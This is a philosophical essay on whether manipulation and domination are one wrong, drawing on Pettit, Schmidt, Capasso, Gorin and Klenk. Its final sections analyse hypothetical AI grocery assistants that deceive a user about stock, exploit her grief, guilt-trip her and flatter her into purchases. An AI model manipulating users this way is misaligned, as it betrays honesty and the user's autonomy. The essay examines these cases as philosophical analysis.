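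A second argument is about how much nudgers must disclose for their power to be controlled. The philosopher Luc Bovens distinguished the transparency of a type of nudge from the transparency of each token, or single instance. A canteen company makes the type transparent by publishing its policy of putting healthy food first. It could also make a token transparent by putting up a notice beside Tuesday's salad that explains why the salad is there.

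Disclosing the type of nudge is not always enough. If a government announces that it will broadcast subliminal messages, viewers still can't tell whether tonight's programme contains one. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that people should know in each instance whether someone is nudging them. If he is right, premise D seems to hold, because no canteen can make sure that every diner notices whenever it places salad to influence their choice.

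Schmidt thinks this is too demanding. An absent-minded diner could miss even a large notice, but the canteen would not dominate her just because she missed it. He borrows a weaker standard from Bovens, who asks whether a "watchful person" could detect the nudge. Such a person must be able, with reasonable effort, to spot particular nudges and understand the intention behind them. The nudger must publish enough about the kinds of nudge it uses for her to do this. It must also explain how and why it uses them, and keep doing so after they are in place, because citizens need to keep control after giving their initial approval.

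The Dutch law on organ donation seems to meet this standard. In February 2018, the upper house of parliament voted 38 to 36 to register residents as donors unless they opt out. According to an article Schmidt published that year, every permanent resident receives two letters that explain the law and offer an easy way to opt out, then a notice when the registration takes effect, and can still opt out at any time afterwards. Subliminal messages fail the standard even if the government announces them openly, because a viewer could not detect one with reasonable effort.

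Schmidt also compares nudges with ordinary regulation. Few shoppers could say how the European Union's farm subsidies and tariffs have affected the vegetables on sale, or how safety rules shaped the car they drive. A switch from opting in to opting out is simpler than any of these policies, though critics like to contrast nudges with seat-belt laws, which everyone understands. Schmidt's comparison is effective against the claim that nudges are uniquely hard to control. It does not show that citizens control any of these policies well, and a consistent republican might decide that farm subsidies are a problem too.

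Schmidt also admits an exception in a footnote. Framing and anchoring, where the first number people hear pulls their later estimates towards it, are harder to spot than defaults. He advises more care with such nudges where incentives are poor and oversight is weak, and gives American health care as a likely example. The surgeon's survival figure falls within this exception. A watchful patient could work out that ten in a hundred die, but she could not easily discover whether the surgeon always quotes the survival rate or chose it to get her consent.

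Most people are not very watchful when they buy lunch, but this matters less because control can be indirect. A journalist or a patients' group can be watchful on everyone else's behalf, provided such people exist and can get the information. This is harder when each person receives a different nudge, since an outsider can't see what everyone else sees. Schmidt regards personalised nudges more favourably because some let people choose their own default. That kind of personalisation does give people more control, but a nudge tailored by someone else does not.

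### Elections, checks and contestation

A government could publish every nudge it uses and still ignore every objection. Schmidt accepts that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for democratic control, and he takes the other conditions from Pettit. Citizens must have influence over what the government does, and equal access to that influence. Their influence must also push policy in a direction they favour, because merely making some difference to the result is not control.

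Besides elections, republicans want courts, regulators and other bodies that can check the government. They also want contestation, the standing ability to challenge a decision before someone who can change it. Few citizens have time to follow nudging policy, so Pettit relies heavily on public interest groups that specialise in areas such as consumer affairs and health. Officials must defend their decisions publicly, with reasons relevant to every citizen.

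Schmidt argues that nudges are especially well suited to this kind of control. They are cheap and easy to introduce locally, so a hospital's ethics board, a works council or student representatives at a school can oversee them. He adds that nudging has been widely researched and covered in the press, and that its supporters usually test whether their policies work. These last two points are weaker. A newspaper can embarrass a nudge unit, but its readers control the unit only if somebody then has to respond. Tests of effectiveness show whether a nudge changed people's behaviour, but not always whether those people wanted it to.

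Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for whether such a system is good enough. If the state decides to build a prison near someone's home, she may be angry, but under a properly shared system of control she has good reason to think that she was unlucky and that the decision did not depend on any hostility towards her. An employee who dislikes the new pension default could think the same if her objection had counted for as much as anyone else's, but not if the finance director had picked the default alone and had no duty to hear her.

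Schmidt's reply therefore defeats the claim that nudging must dominate. It does not show that any particular nudger avoids domination, and he doesn't suggest that it does. He thinks private companies usually fail on both transparency and control, and uses this to argue for more public nudging.

### Why an open option is not enough

Defenders of nudging usually answer worries about freedom by pointing out that nobody has lost an option. Schmidt thinks this is a good answer to someone who shares Berlin's view of liberty but not to a republican, because the kindly master's slave has his options open too. It doesn't help to add that the nudge steers people towards what they already want, because even if a master and his slave want the same things for years, the slave still depends on that continuing.

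An opt-out lets an employee decide whether she stays in the scheme, but somebody else still sets the rules. Suppose her employer raises the default contribution from 4% to 9% of her pay, or moves everyone's savings into another fund. She can reverse the change for herself once she notices it, but she and her colleagues have to keep checking. If the employer could also abolish the opt-out, even her freedom to leave would depend on his goodwill, so a legal right to leave would protect her better.

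Schmidt mentions the political theorist Chris Mills, who argues that nudges do not domineer if people can easily resist them. Domination comes in degrees, and someone who knows they can refuse with one click is much less dominated than a slave. But much of a default's effect comes from people who never consider refusing. The opt-out mainly protects those who pay attention, and leaves the rest about as dependent on the employer's judgement as they would be without it.

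### Power that nobody uses

Many philosophers deny that an unused power takes away anyone's freedom. On the pure negative view, which Moen associates with Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, a person is free to do something as long as nobody prevents her. Others think freedom depends on how likely interference is, an objection *Being Free, Feeling Free* lists among the difficulties for republicans. If either view is right, a trustworthy employer with complete power over the pension default hardly threatens anyone's freedom.

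Republicans can point to what dependence does to people. An employee whose boss could sack her for her opinions will probably watch what she says, even if he has never sacked anyone. Part of Pettit's case, as Simpson explains, is that people are not free if they need to ingratiate themselves with the powerful. This is persuasive about bosses but applies much less well to nudgers. Hardly anybody flatters the manager who picks the default pension fund, and most of the staff don't know who she is. Pettit accepts that people can be dominated without knowing it, and says that someone who learns of it later will recognise that she was badly placed all along. The complaint against a hidden nudger then rests on dependence alone, without the fear and flattery that make the boss's power plainly objectionable.

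The philosopher Niko Kolodny takes the sceptical case further in *The Pecking Order* (2023). He attributes two views to republicans. The first is "possibilism", the view that "once the will can encroach on you, you are dominated", even if its owner is firmly disposed to hold back. The second is "will universality", the view that any will can dominate, including the will of a group. He argues that these views together make domination inescapable, because some set of people could always band together against you.

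His argument draws on Simpson, who imagines a slave with three benevolent masters. No master can overpower the slave alone, but any two can together. Simpson argues that if one master's benevolence does not free a slave, neither does the benevolence of three, and that everyone who lives among other people is in the slave's position. The state can protect individuals from one another, but then somebody has to control the state. If the people as a whole control it, they seem to become a master too. If this were right, it would undermine Schmidt's remedy, since democratic control of a nudge unit would only put each citizen under a larger power.

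Kolodny thinks that what people really resent in slavery and caste is being another person's inferior. As Pettit describes Kolodny's account, unequal power makes someone inferior only if the stronger party uses or welcomes it, or the weaker one submits. An organisation can't be anybody's superior in this sense, though the individuals who run it can. The inequality is also less objectionable when it is brief, limited in scope or easy to escape. A pension default with a working opt-out is limited and easy to escape, so the employee seems to have much less to complain about on Kolodny's theory than on Pettit's.

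Pettit's reply rests on the difference between what an existing agent can do and what might happen. An employer who can legally sack you has that power now, even if he never uses it, just as someone sitting in an armchair may be able to swim. Your neighbours might one day form a mob, but that mob doesn't yet exist. The risk of harm matters in both cases, and it matters more when harm is more likely. But you have a further reason to object to the employer's position, because he already has power over you.

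Pettit argues that an agent must also know about its power in order to have it. Strangers who would each gladly join in an attack do not dominate anyone while they are unaware of one another, but the racist customers of a café dominate a newcomer if each of them knows that the rest would back him up. Kolodny objects that ignorance is hardly an external constraint and that the strangers will probably discover their strength. Pettit grants that they may, but says this makes domination likely in the future, not actual now.

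He answers the worry about the people as a whole in a similar way. Citizens can control a government by following plans that the constitution gives them, such as voting, protesting or going to court, but none of these is a plan for persecuting a chosen individual. Similarly, drivers who avoid collisions by following the rules of the road do not gain the ability to attack cyclists together.

The reply is strongest where the power belongs to an organised body. A nudge unit already exists, knows what it can do and can change a default without recruiting anyone, so a critic of its power is worrying about a real agent. Pettit is less convincing about loose groups. If the café's customers all gave up their racism, the newcomer would be free of them, yet a master's change of heart does not free his slave. Pettit can say that the reformed master could still interfere whenever he chose, whereas no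 reformed customer could count on the others to join in. Even so, the newcomer's freedom depends partly on other people's goodwill, which is what republicans wanted to avoid.

Other republicans escape Kolodny's charges by narrowing the definition of domination. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke argues that a mere capacity to interfere is far too broad a test. Gädeke proposes instead that the ability to interfere at will is domination only if it is based on a lasting, structural inequality of power, and Icardi (2025) defends this view in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*. Kolodny reports in *Replies* that Icardi also thinks this theory captures a kind of unequal power that Kolodny's own theory misses. Pettit disagrees about the mugger and holds that he dominates the victim for as long as the opportunity lasts. On Gädeke's version, an employer who sets the pension default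 may still dominate the staff, because his power comes with his position, but the friends who posted articles about calories do not dominate the drinker, even if they manipulated her.

Pettit in turn has a good objection to Kolodny, which he illustrates with Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law and customs of the time give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If her problem were only inferiority, Torvald could solve it by being fully well disposed towards her and regretting his power. But she would still depend on his goodwill lasting. That dependence is a real loss, and it gives some support to the view that unused power can be objectionable.

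How objectionable domination is depends on what the power covers. Pettit thinks domination in any single choice may always be somewhat bad, but is clearly objectionable only when it threatens the basic liberties, the choices a person needs in order to live well in her society. His rough test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A power to preselect wholemeal bread hardly gives anyone such a reason, but a power over people's savings or over what patients learn before an operation might.

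Looking for a culprit may also be a mistake. Pettit points out that a complaint of domination need not accuse anyone, since it can be addressed to whoever can put things right. A manager who takes over setting the pension default, and finds she can change it without asking anyone, has not wronged her colleagues by accepting the post. They can still ask the employer or the legislature for a say in how she sets the default.

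## Views that treat manipulation and domination as one wrong

A republican may suspect that the complaint about domination already includes the complaint about manipulation. Pettit counts misrepresenting an option as a way of interfering with a choice, and manipulation can misrepresent options. So if someone can manipulate you whenever he likes, and you don't control his power to do it, he dominates you. In that case, it isn't obvious what the charge of manipulation would add.

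In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), someone tells a bicycle owner that only idiots ride bicycles. If she is gullible and easily intimidated, this can stop her from riding as effectively as slashing her tyre would.

The case for treating manipulation and domination as one wrong is even stronger when someone actually manipulates you. He evidently had the power to do it, and you cannot have had much control over that power, or you would have stopped him. Even a short episode counts, since Pettit holds that a mugger dominates his victim while the opportunity lasts. On this view, every unwelcome manipulation is also an instance of domination.

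*The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion* (2024) argues that coercion is objectionable because it creates inequalities of power, and so relationships of subordination like that between master and slave. Manipulation may be wrong for the same reason. But a threat usually works only if the person making it seems able to carry it out, whereas a prisoner with no power over his guard can still manipulate her with a false story.

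Persuasive people also pose a problem for the republican argument. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman points out that anyone with a natural gift for persuasion could talk gullible people out of their savings. If the ability to do this is enough for domination, persuasive people dominate every gullible person they meet. Friedman would therefore count only actual or attempted interference as domination. That would bring domination much closer to manipulation, since both would be things that people do, but it would also mean that a slave whose kindly master never interferes is not dominated. A republican could instead reply that a salesman has much less power over his customers if the law will punish him for cheating them.

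### Wood and the missing manipulator

In *Manipulation as digital invasion*, Capasso (2022) names Grüne-Yanoff and Allen Wood as equating manipulation with domination, but the description fits neither of them well. Grüne-Yanoff argues that the mandate to nudge reduces liberty by itself, even if no one has been manipulated.

Wood set out his view in "Coercion, Manipulation, Exploitation", a chapter in a 2014 collection. According to Gerald Harrison's 2015 review of the collection, Wood defines both coercion and manipulation by what happens to the victim. A coerced person either does not choose what she does, or chooses it because she has no acceptable alternative. Manipulation is subtler and makes the victim's alternatives less attractive without removing them. On this view, only the effect on the victim matters, so there can be manipulation without a manipulator. Harrison sees some sense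 in this, because a fallen tree can pin a person to the ground as firmly as an attacker can.

This is hard to reconcile with domination as Pettit understands it, which is always some agent's power. To equate the two, Wood would need to allow domination without a dominator. Some theorists do. On William Clare Roberts's reading of Marx, for example, market forces dominate producers, who must make whatever is most profitable or go out of business. But domination without a dominator would not help critics of nudging, who object that somebody has imposed a will on somebody else. Harrison has a similar worry about Wood's account, because a barking dog and a person making threats may both force you to cross the road, but only the person has wronged you.

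Wood also opposes building wrongness into the definition of manipulation. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he prefers to use words like "manipulation" for objective facts that can give us reasons to condemn an act. He could therefore hold that manipulation and domination are different things, but that manipulation, when it is wrong, is wrong because it subjects one person to another's will. This view connects the two more plausibly than simply equating them, and Capasso defends something close to it.

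### Manipulation as invasion

Capasso separates what manipulation is from what makes it a problem. As an activity, manipulation misrepresents a set of options to affect how someone understands them, and leaves that person unsure how and why this is happening. It doesn't involve lying. A manipulator may use correct arguments, overwhelm someone with information, or drop options from a list without explaining why.

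Capasso's definition of manipulation is narrower than ordinary usage. Jongepier and Klenk open *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), which includes Capasso's chapter, with Iago planting a handkerchief so that Othello will falsely believe his wife is unfaithful. They call this a clear case of manipulation, but Capasso would apparently have to call it deception.

Pettit calls interference "invasion" when the person subjected to it does not control it. In Capasso's account, manipulation becomes invasion when it takes a decision away from a person and she cannot check or counter the influence. Whether she can depends partly on what Capasso calls a net of protection. This net includes courts, watchdogs, ombudsmen and a critical press, which can discourage hidden influence or at least make it easy to detect and contest.

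Capasso proposes that a digital nudge is an invasion, and so dominates, if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It does not track the user's interests, as when it steers her towards a fraud.
- It distorts options that matter to her. Capasso mentions nudges that make things worse for people with eating disorders.
- It exposes her to misrepresentation that she does not control. Capasso's examples include a Facebook experiment that changed many users' news feeds without telling them.
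- It leaves her no way to check the interference or push back against it.

Capasso's first condition fits poorly with a theory based on control. An employer might enrol the staff in a pension fund with high fees when a staff committee can overturn the choice at any meeting. This default dominates the staff by that condition, because it is bad for them, but not by Pettit's later definition, because they control it, even though they haven't used that control.

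Elsewhere in the chapter, Capasso sets a more demanding standard. Digital manipulation dominates if it affects choices that are significant in social life and is neither suitably justified and transparent nor under democratic control. A trick that gets someone to buy a more expensive shampoo probably doesn't meet this standard, although it could easily meet one of the four conditions. The more demanding standard seems better because it matches Pettit's view that domination is clearly objectionable only when it threatens the basic liberties.

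On either version, manipulation and domination are different things. Capasso writes that a digital nudge's manipulative character is "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition" for domination. It is not sufficient because people may control the manipulation, and it is not necessary because a benevolent manipulator who never acts still has the power to do so, which leaves people unfree even if they know all about it. But Capasso's only explanation of what makes digital manipulation morally problematic is that nobody controls it democratically, so this account identifies only one wrong.

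### Manipulation that people control

If Capasso is right, people should have nothing to complain about once they control the manipulation. This is plausible in some private cases. A smoker might ask her brother to frighten her off cigarettes by whatever trick he likes, provided she can tell him to stop at any time. She can hardly object when he does it. But her request explains this as well as her control does, so the example gives little support to Capasso's view.

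Control that many people share is a more revealing case. Suppose again that the government publishes its subliminal messages about brushing teeth in advance and an elected committee can reject any of them. A viewer who objected and was outvoted has had her fair share of control, so by Capasso's more demanding standard nobody has invaded her choice. But she still brushed her teeth because of a flash she did not consciously see.

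Capasso holds that manipulation is wrong on the face of it, because it fails to respect the integrity of people's cognitive capacities. But Capasso takes this to show only that manipulation needs a justification, and uses republican theory to decide whether it has one.

A justification may cancel a wrong or merely outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a man who uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He may be right to do so, but it would have been better to find another way, which suggests that the tactic was still objectionable in some respect. The same is true of the subliminal messages. If an ordinary advertisement would have persuaded just as many people to brush their teeth, the government should have used the advertisement. The public controls both equally in this example, so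 a difference in control can't be the reason. Something about how the messages work must count against them, and Capasso's account of invasion does not explain what.

### How Pettit and Schmidt use the two ideas

Pettit and Schmidt both approve of some nudging, but manipulation plays a different part in their arguments. For Pettit, whether a nudge interferes depends partly on whether it manipulates, and control matters only if someone has a power to interfere. Capasso reports that Pettit sees no general answer to whether nudges manipulate. Pettit does not consider opt-out organ donation manipulative, because he thinks the default conveys information and does not distort the options. Levy similarly argues that a default can work as a recommendation.

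Much then depends on what Pettit means by "unduly" when he approves of nudges that are not unduly manipulative. If he means that people cannot control the nudge, the condition adds nothing to the theory of domination. If he means something about how the nudge affects their reasoning, he needs a test like those of Noggle or Klenk, and he cannot get one from the idea of control.

In a footnote, Schmidt excludes policies that are plainly inappropriate because of what makes them manipulative, such as lying or deceit. He keeps nudges whose manipulativeness is disputed or a matter of degree, since excluding all of those would mean giving up nudging. He suggests asking what underlying features might make these nudges problematic instead of arguing about whether they manipulate, and he investigates one such feature, alien control.

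Schmidt's footnote leaves room for manipulation to be wrong because of underlying features other than uncontrolled power. He excludes lies without first asking who controls the liar. If a parliament could veto every false statement a ministry planned to make, and let one through, the ministry would still have lied. So Schmidt also relies on a standard other than control, though he says little about it.

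### Gorin on gamification

In another chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, the philosopher Moti Gorin says that all manipulation is domination. He writes about gamification, which adds the goals and rules of a game to an activity that does not ordinarily have them. For example, schools give children points for reading, recovery groups award coins for staying sober, and social networks display counts of likes and followers.

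Gorin counts a deliberate, non-coercive influence as manipulation if it meets any of four conditions. The influencer may believe the other person lacks sufficient reason to do what he wants. He may believe she has a good reason but not be moved by it himself. He may be moved by her reason but get her to act on a different one. Or he may use a method that doesn't reliably track reasons at all. To illustrate the third, Gorin imagines inviting a friend to a concert because he is sure the friend will enjoy it. He knows saying so won't work, so he mentions the burritos next door, which he finds disgusting.

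Gamification manipulates people in much the same way. Awarding points for reading gives a child another reason to read, one unrelated to the good reasons for reading a book. Gorin still thinks that points for reading and coins for sobriety are generally acceptable. He is more critical of online platforms, which he thinks manipulate billions of people for shabby commercial ends.

To connect this with domination, Gorin adapts an account by Samuel Arnold and John Harris, who hold that someone's power over you is arbitrary unless effective rules force him to track your interests when he uses it. Gorin replaces "interests" with "reasons", and "power" with "influence" because power may be too political a notion for dealings between individuals. On his version, influence is arbitrary, and so counts as domination, insofar as nothing reliably forces the influencer to track the other person's reasons.

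These two substitutions largely explain why domination and manipulation coincide on this view. They replace an account of who holds power and under what rules with one of how people influence each other, which uses nearly the same test as Gorin's account of manipulation. The new account also has the odd implication that a man who joins a recovery group, asks for the sobriety coin and can leave whenever he likes is dominated, although he controls the arrangement and Gorin sees nothing generally wrong with it.

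Gorin, prompted by Capasso, recognises part of the problem. Republican domination is a relationship that can exist without any interaction, whereas nobody can manipulate you without influencing you. Gorin therefore distinguishes relational domination, which is the slave's condition, from interactive domination, in which another person's arbitrary will actually affects what you do. He accepts that conclusions about one do not carry over directly to the other. He also doubts that manipulation is wrong because it involves a loss of freedom. Given these concessions, his claim that all manipulation is domination is compatible with the distinction between the two complaints, because he uses "domination" in a different sense from Pettit.

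### The same merging in writing about AI

Some work on algorithms also treats the two complaints as one. Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that the algorithms behind online advertising and social media dominate their users. He uses an earlier definition from Pettit, under which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity.

One of Hamilton's examples is a man secretly shopping for an engagement ring. He uses a private browser window so that ads on other devices don't spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with or misled him, but he has changed his behaviour to suit a system he can't control. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master to avoid punishment. Hamilton admits that the stakes are trivial, but his complaint is purely about power.

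Hamilton raises the other complaint when he turns to what people think and feel. He cites the Facebook experiment that Capasso mentions, in which researchers made users' feeds more positive or more negative and the users' own posts shifted in the same direction. Hamilton concludes that algorithms can interfere at will with people's emotions and political beliefs, "influencing them subconsciously" by promoting some content and suppressing the rest.

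Hamilton's argument works without the word "subconsciously". If a platform announced every Monday which posts it would hide that week but ignored all objections, it would still dominate its users by his formula. He doesn't say whether he includes the word because people find it harder to contest an influence they don't notice, or because he has a separate objection to what the platform does to their reasoning.

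The first reading suits the rest of the article better. Hamilton grants that recent research dispels at least some fears about the harm these algorithms do, but argues that their potential to influence society still compromises people's liberty. That reply works well for a complaint of domination, but not for an accusation that the platforms have manipulated their users, which would require showing that they had actually done so.

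### What would refute the unity view

A single case of one without the other would refute the view that manipulation and domination are identical, and the kindly master who never misleads his slave already looks like such a case. Careful defenders of unity will therefore say that one wrong is a form of the other. They might hold that manipulation is one way of dominating people. The kindly master is no problem for this view, since it allows for other ways, and only a case of manipulation without domination would refute it. Someone might instead claim that all domination is a kind of manipulation, which a case of domination without manipulation would refute.

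A clear case of manipulation without domination and a clear case of domination without manipulation would therefore refute every version of the view on which either wrong includes the other. Finding no such cases would not prove that there is only one wrong, since two different wrongs can always occur together. For example, a burglar who always breaks a window to get in commits both theft and damage.

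The cases have to be clear. Gädeke's narrow definition, on which only lasting, structural power dominates, would make it too easy to find manipulation without domination. The example should also convince someone who agrees with Pettit about the mugger, so the person being manipulated must control the manipulator's power to influence them. In a case of domination without manipulation, the dominating party must be open about what it does and not interfere with people's reasoning. Otherwise, someone who treats the two as one wrong can say that the case involves some manipulation.

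## Can an assistant manipulate without dominating?

Suppose the user of the grocery assistant wants to give up sweetened yoghurt but knows that she ignores advice. She tells the assistant to wean her off it by whatever trick works, and not to say which trick it is using. One Friday it falsely tells her that the sweetened kind has sold out, and she buys the plain. She can end the arrangement at any time by typing one word, and she can open a log of every trick it has used.

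The assistant manipulates her by most of the usual tests. It hid what it was doing, gave her a false belief, and picked the message for its effect, whether or not the message showed her a reason to eat less sugar. It also misrepresented an option, which Pettit counts as interference. But it doesn't seem to dominate her. As Capasso argues, interference is domination only where control is absent, and this user has about as much control as the woman who gave her partner the key to the sweet cupboard. This conclusion doesn't depend on one theory, since many theories of domination involve an absence of control or limitation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

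The example works only if the assistant cannot use its tricks on the decision to cancel. If it could invent an encouraging blood test result just as she was thinking of stopping, she would have lost control of the arrangement. The provider must also be unable to change the software, because a company that can delete the cancel command has a power she does not control. The example therefore assumes that she runs the software on her own computer and nobody else can change it.

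She has little to complain about, like the smoker who asked her brother to frighten her off cigarettes. The example shows that manipulation can occur without domination, but perhaps not that it can be wrong without domination. A harsher version is better evidence for the second claim. The assistant reminds her, in the week of the anniversary of her father's death, that he died of diabetes, and she puts the yoghurt back. This follows the letter of her instructions, since she had said "whatever works", but she is appalled when she reads the log, and cancels. Her complaint is presumably against the people who designed the software to use grief in this way, although they no longer have any power over what it does in her kitchen.

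### Power over a single evening

Someone who thinks manipulation always dominates has a good reply. The user could have ended the arrangement on any day, but she could not have stopped that reminder, because she did not see what the assistant was doing until the reminder had worked. On that evening the assistant had a power over her choice that she did not control, and the same is true of every successful manipulation. Even brief power can dominate, since Pettit's mugger has power over his victim for only a few minutes.

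One success is weaker evidence of power than this reply requires. On Pettit's account, the dominating party must be able to interfere more or less at will. A beginner who hits the bullseye once cannot hit it at will, and a reminder that worked on a sad Friday might only have annoyed the user on Saturday. But this objection applies only to unreliable manipulators. An assistant that has filled one household's shopping basket for a year may have learned fairly precisely which appeals work on which evenings.

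Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* raises a problem with inferring domination from a single act. If the mugger dominates everyone in the park he could shoot, the idea of domination is far too broad. If he dominates only the person he is pointing his gun at, domination becomes a kind of interference, and the republican idea that unused power matters is lost. The argument from the successful trick has the same problem. Its only evidence of the assistant's power is that the trick worked, so the charge of domination adds nothing to the charge of manipulation.

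Pettit can answer that the power existed before anyone used it. The mugger in his example dominates the victim as soon as he has noticed her and is ready to act, and an assistant with a trick prepared may be in the same position. This answer is fair, and it probably means that many manipulators have a little uncontrolled power.

Domination comes in degrees, and a small amount may not matter much. Pettit accepts that people can relate as equals without protection against interference that imposes only trivial penalties. By this standard, a power over one week's yoghurt that the user can end by typing a word is slight. The manipulation was serious, though, because it exploited her father's death. Anyone who says that manipulation is wrong because it dominates therefore has to explain how so little domination could make it so seriously wrong.

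The more effective reply is that the user kept control throughout. Controlling a power does not require approving each use of it in advance. Someone who hires a strict personal trainer doesn't know what he will shout at her in each session, but she can tell him to stop, and she can fire him. Republican theorists need this point too, because if control had to be exercised at the moment of influence, a democratic government would dominate its citizens whenever it did something they did not foresee.

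This reply works better the sooner the user can find out what happened. If she reads the log every week, an unwelcome trick can go uncorrected for a week at most. Without a log, she would not know when to use the cancel command.

### An open guilt trip

A different user has never asked anyone to steer her. Her assistant fills the basket with healthy food, and when she adds crisps, it writes that it worked hard on her shopping and that it hurts to see her spoil it. She knows the message is meant to make her remove the crisps, but she feels a pang of guilt and takes them out. Several rival assistants would do her shopping at the same price, and she could move her lists to one in two minutes.

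Klenk has a similar example. Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he has made. Klenk regards this as a paradigm of manipulation, although Mark conceals nothing. In another of Klenk's examples, Taylor takes a cheap room in a fraternity house in an expensive city. He hates drinking but joins in because he feels he has to if he wants to keep the room.

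These two examples also show that openness does not rule out domination. Taylor's housemates may be able to make him move out, and Carola has been married for years to a man who takes rejection badly. Their manipulators probably also have power over them, because Taylor and Carola would lose a great deal by leaving, while the grocery user would lose two minutes.

Nobody forced her, and she did not decide that the assistant had a point. She gave in to guilt, which had no bearing on whether to eat crisps, and the assistant used that guilt because it works. The assistant manipulated her according to Klenk's test, and also according to Noggle's if guilt is the wrong response to a piece of software. Susser and colleagues would deny that this is manipulation, as they do with other open guilt trips.

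The charge of domination is much weaker. Pettit might count the guilt trip as interference, since attaching a penalty to an option is one way of replacing it, and a pang of guilt is a penalty. But the penalty is small, she expected it, and she could have kept the crisps. It is hard to say that the assistant could control her choice at will, even for that moment, and it can try again next Friday only if she lets it.

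She might become fond of the assistant and give in to please it. Pettit discusses a similar case in a footnote: a person can have good reason to defer to someone because she wants to win their affection, and this does not show that the other person has any power to interfere with her. But fondness makes it harder to leave, and the example depends on her being able to leave easily. The example would also fail if all the rival assistants used the same guilt trips.

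This is the clearest example so far of manipulation without domination. The user did not ask for the influence, so her consent cannot excuse it, and she can easily escape it.

### A subordinate who flatters

In a third household, the assistant tells its user that she has a rare instinct for food. It then suggests a £30 bottle of olive oil, and she buys it. She can dismiss the assistant whenever she likes, and it has no comparable power over her.

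Republicans usually treat flattery as something weaker people resort to. A courtier who flatters the king into making his nephew a bishop has manipulated the king, but the king still dominates him, because the courtier remains at the king's mercy.

Critics can answer that some courtiers really do rule. If the king has believed every word for twenty years, his right to dismiss the courtier protects him very little, because the courtier also shapes his opinion of whom to dismiss. The king has what Pettit calls virtual control, even while he enjoys the compliments, if he would notice and act when the advice began to go against him; otherwise, his power is only a formality.

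The grocery user is probably safe by this test, since she will see the price of the olive oil on her bill. She would be less safe if the assistant flattered her about her judgement of people and then advised her to drop a friend, because she would have no similar way to discover the mistake. Flattery also tends to work best on people who don't recognise it, so it is a weaker example than the guilt trip, which was obvious from the start.

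The assistant may also be working for someone else. If the company that provides it earns a commission on the olive oil, a user who dismisses the assistant escapes its flattery but gains no control over the company, which is still free to flatter its other customers.

### What secrecy does

These examples differ mainly in what the user could find out. People cannot correct an influence they do not detect, so someone who manipulates them secretly and repeatedly will usually have power over them that they do not control. This explains much of the appeal of treating manipulation and domination as one wrong.

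But concealment leads to domination only by weakening control, and other arrangements can restore that control. The first user could read a log, a consumer group could inspect the assistant on her behalf, or the law could require the provider to keep records for a regulator. In each case the trick would still be hidden while it worked, but the provider would find it harder to keep using tricks that people object to.

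How often manipulation occurs without domination therefore depends on whether manipulation must be hidden. If Susser and colleagues are right that it must, manipulation usually brings some domination, and the exceptions depend on special safeguards such as the log. If Klenk is right that it need not be, there are many ordinary exceptions, including guilt trips, nagging and emotional blackmail by people the victim could easily avoid.

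### Software without intentions

All three examples assume that software can manipulate people, which many accounts of manipulation seem to rule out. In "Manipulative machines", a chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's collection, Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson discuss the philosopher Marcia Baron, who thinks that manipulation requires a particular state of mind. The manipulator must intend to get someone to do something and care too little about that person as an agent. The philosopher Kate Manne agrees about the intention but thinks it may be unconscious. In her example, Joan sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, with no conscious wish to make them feel guilty.

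On either view, if an assistant has no intentions, only the people behind it can manipulate anyone. Gorin reaches the same conclusion by comparing software to a chef's tools. A better handle gives the chef more control over the knife, but the handle doesn't manipulate the knife. Gorin thinks that algorithms and platform designs are manipulative only in a derivative sense, because people use them to manipulate.

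Klenk's account requires less because it defines manipulation by what the manipulator fails to care about, so on his view people sometimes manipulate without meaning to. But his manipulator still wants some effect and chooses a method for some reason, and it is disputed whether software does either. In his article on online manipulation, Klenk leaves open the possibility that some digital technologies are agents in the relevant sense.

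Pepp and colleagues try to define manipulation without referring to the manipulator's state of mind. They start from accounts that define it by the influence alone. On Anne Barnhill's account, for example, manipulation makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal, in ways that typically do not serve that person's interests. This definition is too broad, as Pepp and colleagues show with the example of Jane, who is superstitious about cracks in the pavement. She mistakes a streak of mud for a crack, becomes anxious and steps around it. The mud has given her a false belief and an unsuitable emotion, but it has not manipulated her.

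They therefore add that a behaviour or feature manipulates people only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence them in that way. Mud that looks like a crack may frighten people, but that is not why it looks like one. An advertising algorithm, by contrast, shows someone a particular advertisement because people like her tend to click on it, which can be true whether or not the algorithm has anything like a mind.

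Pepp and colleagues favour adopting a concept of manipulation that includes machines because it would serve people better, though they do not insist that people already use the word this way. They also consider the alternative of treating talk of manipulative machines as loose but useful. One advantage of adopting the broader concept is that a regulator could act against a harmful system without first proving what anybody intended.

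Suppose two assistants produce the guilt trip's line about being hurt. In one, the line survived training because users who saw it accepted more of the healthy food. The other picked it up from sentimental writing, and its effect on users played no part in why it appears. Under their condition, only the first assistant could be manipulating its user. The user can't tell which one she has by reading the message, because the difference lies in how each assistant came to produce it.

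Suppose nobody at the first company knew that training had favoured guilt trips. Gorin thinks manipulation requires deliberate influence by a person, so he would find no manipulator here, whereas Pepp and colleagues could call the assistant one. Their answer fits the user's experience better. Somebody might still be at fault for failing to check.

If manipulation does not require intention, an assistant that is aware of nothing can manipulate users without itself dominating them, because Pettit requires an agent to know of its power. The provider may still dominate them, since it is an agent and knows that it can change the assistant. It may not yet know that it could make users feel guilty about crisps, and on Pettit's view it lacks that particular power until it finds out, but it still has its general power over what the assistant does.

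### What researchers have measured

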